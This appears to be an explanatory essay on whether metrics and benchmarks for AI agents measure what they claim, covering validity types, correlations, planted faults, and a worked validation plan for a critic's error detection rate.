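Benchmark developers often provide little evidence that their benchmarks measure what they claim to. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence of validity. The reviewers accepted data or an argument, for example that the tasks came from real programming work. Only 35.2% of papers compared the benchmark with others that measure a similar quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Most papers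 defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewed papers also predate most process metrics for agents, so the review can't show whether those metrics have better support.

### Does the test cover the whole concept?

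*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full concept or only a part that is easy to measure. Early web search experiments are an example of partial coverage. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, in which several teams concluded that links between web pages didn't help rank results and probably made the results worse. Links are in fact extremely useful for web search, but TREC's tasks at the time didn't represent how people use the web.

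Tests of agents can have similar gaps. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) divides the quality of customer service work into three attributes: whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the company's policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. A database check, a judge model and a check of the trace may track these attributes very differently, even if evaluators call all three results "success". To find out how well each one tracks them, the paper calls for people to label each attribute separately and independently of the automatic evaluators.

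### Do similar metrics agree, and different ones disagree?

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were suitable for analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. This could mean that some of the benchmarks are poor, or that "bias" covers several distinct things. As Thomas and colleagues point out, disagreement between two measures doesn't establish which one is wrong.

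Agreement can also be misleading, since two metrics may agree only because they use the same method. In Desai and colleagues' data, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When they grouped benchmarks only by whether a judge model scored them, a shared concept no longer predicted similarity. Two teamwork metrics that rely on the same judge model could therefore agree because of the judge. Thomas and colleagues report an extreme case from TREC in 2024, in which two researchers who knew which language model tool the evaluators were using submitted a search system that reordered its results with that tool. The system scored well.

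A metric's results should also differ from those of metrics for other qualities. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right response is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. The study covered only tasks with a single question and response, not agents, but evaluators could test agent metrics the same way.

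*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents. On R-Judge, where models classify records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time beat five of the models. The paper warns against relying on F1 alone when correct "safe" answers matter, because F1 does not count them. If half the records were unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.67. The evidence was better for AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. After the paper accounted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with models' resistance to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. But the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two tests partly measure the same thing.

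Chen and colleagues tested whether CoCoBench's four coordination scores are distinct from one another. They applied all four formulas to GPT-5.6 Sol's 897 runs and found correlations between −0.10 and 0.16, so the scores contain different information about that model's runs. This doesn't show that each score measures the kind of coordination it is named after, because four columns of random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated. GPT-5.6 Sol also averages 0.96 or higher on three of the four kinds of task, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with anything.

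The scores are less distinct when different models are compared. Across the published averages for all 11 models, the scores for keeping to an order, sharing a tool and handing things over correlate with one another at 0.67 to 0.82. Eleven models are too few for precise estimates, but these three scores may largely reflect one general ability. The score for dividing the work correlates negatively with the other three, at −0.25 to −0.43. Someone choosing a model needs the scores to be distinct across models, and correlations within one model's runs can't establish that.

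### Does the metric respond to planted faults?

An evaluator can also deliberately vary how much of a problem is present and check whether the score changes accordingly. Mazumder and colleagues tested their four teamwork metrics this way, using teams of Llama 3.1 8B agents and three levels of each problem.

| What the researchers increased | Expected effect | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
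| Pressure from other agents to break a rule | More violations | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| Plausibility of a false statement | More responses that rely on it | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Intensity of the leakage test | More private text in the next task | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.31 |
| Isolation of agents from one another | Markers travel less far | −0.31 | −0.46 to −0.14 |

All four scores moved in the expected direction, though the change in leakage could be due to chance. This is useful evidence that the metrics respond to the problems they are supposed to detect. It doesn't show that teams with better scores do better work, because Mazumder and colleagues don't report how the scores correlate with task success and leave that question to future research. They compared their metrics with the models' ranks on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of general quality, and three of the four correlated with it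 at 0.80. With only four models, a random ranking would reach at least 0.80 one time in six, so the comparison can't show whether the metrics measure more than general ability.

Chen and colleagues used a related check when they built CoCoBench, keeping only tasks on which a reference policy with privileged information scored close to the maximum. The scoring formulas therefore reward at least one good solution to every task, but the check doesn't show that the formulas penalize bad coordination.

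Planted faults are convenient because the evaluator knows where they are and what the correct version looks like, but they may be easier to find than natural errors. Someone who changes one line of a correct program leaves the surrounding code, comments and tests as they were, so the faulty line contradicts them. An agent that has misunderstood a request may write code, comments and tests that all agree with the misunderstanding. Tsui's models could often correct inserted errors but rarely caught natural ones. Those natural errors had already escaped correction once, however, so the comparison probably overstates the gap. Planted faults are a good way to test whether a score responds to a problem, but an evaluator needs natural errors to estimate how many real ones a checker will catch.

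### Does the metric predict anything new?

Across the ten agents that Luo and colleagues tested, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. This does not by itself establish predictive validity, because every successful repair also counts as a success in final accuracy. The two numbers would therefore be related even if the repair rate predicted nothing else.

General ability is a further explanation. Some additional correlations can be calculated from the rates that Luo and colleagues report for each agent.

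| Rates compared across the ten agents | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Repair rate and final accuracy | 0.98 |
| Initial accuracy and final accuracy | 0.98 |
| Repair rate and initial accuracy | 0.97 |
| Error detection rate and final accuracy | −0.92 |

Initial accuracy, measured before any repair, predicts final accuracy just as well as the repair rate does. Agents that write better first candidates also repair more of their errors, so ten agents are too few to separate the two. The negative correlation in the last row probably arises because weaker agents make more obvious mistakes.

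Destefanis and Aste looked for network properties that correlated with success in their teams of coding agents. Runs with more messages and more writing to files failed more often, while runs with more reading succeeded more often. Together, these associations explained about a tenth of the variation in results. They don't show that extra messages cause failure, since a run that is going well needs fewer messages to fix problems. The number of messages can also reflect what information agents lack. In eight-agent teams on the distributed task, the four agents with no part of the specification sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

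A stricter test is whether a process metric predicts a result better than the information an evaluator already has. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, applied this to 1,255 runs in which small agents had to write a test that exposes a known bug. An evaluator can easily see whether the new test fails on the buggy code and what the run cost. The hidden result was whether the test also passes once the real fix is in place, passes again when repeated, and still fails after an unrelated change to the code. Failing on the buggy code did not settle the hidden result, because only 208 of the 722 tests that did so met the hidden requirements.

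Judge models then rated the quality of the work in each run, without seeing the fix or the results. Yan and colleagues computed

added value = AUROC using outcome, cost and process score − AUROC using outcome and cost alone

where the outcome is only the visible one. They always made predictions for a software project that they had left out when fitting the statistical model. Four judges with up to 14 billion parameters added at most 0.023, which could be zero. A judge with 32 billion parameters added 0.050, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.095. But when the evaluator also knew eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run tests, the larger judge added only 0.020, which could again be zero.

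On its own, the larger judge had an AUROC of 0.728. A paper could have presented this number alone as strong evidence that process quality predicts the result, although most of the information was available from the visible outcome, the cost and a few counts. Telling the judge the test's result on the buggy code raised its AUROC by 0.103, so evaluators also need to report what a judge could see. The agents were small and the experiment covered only one type of task, so a stronger judge might add more with other agents or tasks.

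### Does the score follow when someone changes the system?

A model with more general ability is usually also better at checking its work, so comparisons between models can't easily separate the two. An experiment that changes only how a system checks its work avoids this problem.

Luo and colleagues came close to this when they trained three small models on a stronger model's checks and repairs. The share of runs in which a wrong candidate ended up right rose by 5.6 to 9.7 percentage points. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of the stronger model's complete runs on the same tasks. This raised success rates by 1.1 to 8.6 points, while training on checks and repairs alone raised them by 9.7 to 16.9. So extra training in general doesn't explain the whole gain.

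This is better evidence than the 0.98 correlation, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. But the share of wrong candidates that end up right depends on both detection and repair, so it can't show whether the error detection rate measures detection specifically. The training also improved the first candidates.

### A validation plan for the error detection rate

To validate the rate, an evaluator should begin with a specific claim, such as that the rate predicts which of several critics will find the most errors in programs that agents write from ordinary requests. The evaluator would then need to give every critic the same work. In Luo and colleagues' study, each agent checked its own candidates, which can have a large effect on the rate. A checker that is better at finding both easy and hard errors can still have a lower rate than another if more of the errors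 it faces are hard.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors caught | 90% | 95% |
| Hard errors caught | 40% | 50% |
| Share of its own errors that are easy | 80% | 20% |
| Detection rate on its own errors | 80% | 59% |
| Detection rate on a common pool, half easy | 65% | 72.5% |

Checker A looks far better when each checks its own work, but the common pool puts them in the right order.

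The pool might contain 300 natural errors from several agents, 300 planted errors and 600 correct programs. Some of the errors should be forgotten requirements, like the librarian's exemption for children, and the critic should see the original request so that it can find them. Hidden tests and human reviewers, not the critics under test, would establish which programs are wrong. With 300 natural errors, a detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

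To compare natural and planted errors fairly, the evaluator needs to match their difficulty. A separate panel of checkers could estimate each error's difficulty from how often they catch it. The evaluator would then choose planted errors with the same range of difficulty as the natural ones. If the critics still rank differently on the two kinds, planted errors aren't a good substitute for natural ones.

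Every critic should judge the whole pool of programs several times, in separate sessions. A critic can raise its detection rate just by flagging more programs, so that rate has to be validated together with the false alarm rate on the correct programs, for example by combining the two into d′.

The next step is to predict results on tasks that were not used to build the pool. If one critic catches 60% of errors and another catches 40%, testing each on about 95 wrong programs would give an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Confirming an effect on the final success rate takes many more runs. Suppose the coder gets 30% of programs wrong and repairs half of the errors the critic reports. The 20-point difference in detection then changes the success rate by only 3 points (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5), and confirming that change would take about 3,000 runs per critic. Starting both critics from the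 same saved programs would reduce the number of runs needed.

The prediction should also do better than simpler ones, such as that the model that writes the best programs will be the best critic. Testing this requires many critics, because with only ten, a correlation of 0.6 between scores on the pool and later results would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

Finally, the evaluator would change one critic and keep everything else the same, including the coder and the harness. The librarian's reviewer is a simple case because it saw only the planner's message. The evaluator would randomly assign some tasks to a version that also sees the user's request, and the rest to the original. The new version should catch more forgotten requirements, first in the pool and then on unseen tasks, and the finished programs should improve.

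The plan is worth carrying out only if some results would count against the metric. The evaluator should set the thresholds in advance, as Destefanis and Aste did by registering both the prediction and the test for six of their eight hypotheses.

| Result | What would follow |
|---|---|
| One critic's rate changes between sessions as much as the critics differ | The rate can't rank these critics |
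| Critics rank differently on natural and planted errors of equal difficulty | Results for planted errors say little about natural ones |
| Skill at writing programs predicts later catches just as well | The rate adds nothing to an ordinary programming benchmark |
| The ranking doesn't carry over to unseen tasks | The rate describes only this pool |
| The improved critic catches more errors, but the finished programs are no better | The rate may measure detection, but it is a poor guide to the critic's value with this coder |

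Success would support using the rate for critics but not necessarily for self-checks, because a model might recognize an error in the pool but never run the test that would reveal the same error in its own program. Evaluators would still need Luo and colleagues' method of replaying an agent's candidates to find out what the agent does with its own work. They would also have to keep part of the pool secret so that developers couldn't train critics on it.

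### A metric can be useful without all this

A developer who wants to fix a particular team may not need such demanding validation. Mazumder and colleagues compare their benchmark to software that flags risky code before it causes a crash, and call it a diagnostic tool, not a certification. If a marker disappears where one agent merges two reports, the developer can read the trace, see what went missing and change the team. Marker scores don't have to predict success in general for this purpose, because the developer checks each warning individually.

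This is a good argument, but usefulness for debugging is also a testable claim. If 15 of 20 runs that a metric flags contain a real fault, compared with 5 of 20 chosen at random, the metric saves the developer time. If the numbers are about the same, reading random traces would work just as well. This comparison takes an afternoon or a few days and doesn't require thousands of runs.

The argument no longer works when people use average scores to choose between systems, because then nobody checks the individual warnings. Mazumder and colleagues partly do this when they recommend GPT 4.1 mini where strict separation between tasks matters, although none of the differences in leaked private text was statistically significant after correction. A developer could use the same scores to find leaks, but they are weak evidence for choosing one model over another.

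A metric's validity depends on what it is used for. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they want clearer justification for interpreting its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. *Safety, or Just Capability?* similarly recommends tying each claim to particular agents, targets, model versions and populations. A detection rate that helps a company choose a critic for short Python programs could be useless for choosing one that reviews medical records.

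*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a government-supported report from Australia's Gradient Institute, also treats validity as central. It lists failures to look for, including information lost between agents and agents that reinforce one another's errors. It recommends combining simulations, data from real use, comparisons with baselines and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, while exposing the organization to possible harm only gradually. It offers these methods as a toolkit to adapt, because the field has no mature standards. A company following this advice might use a critic's detection rate to decide whether the critic is ready for a supervised trial, then count the errors that people still find in the programs it approved, before letting it work alone.
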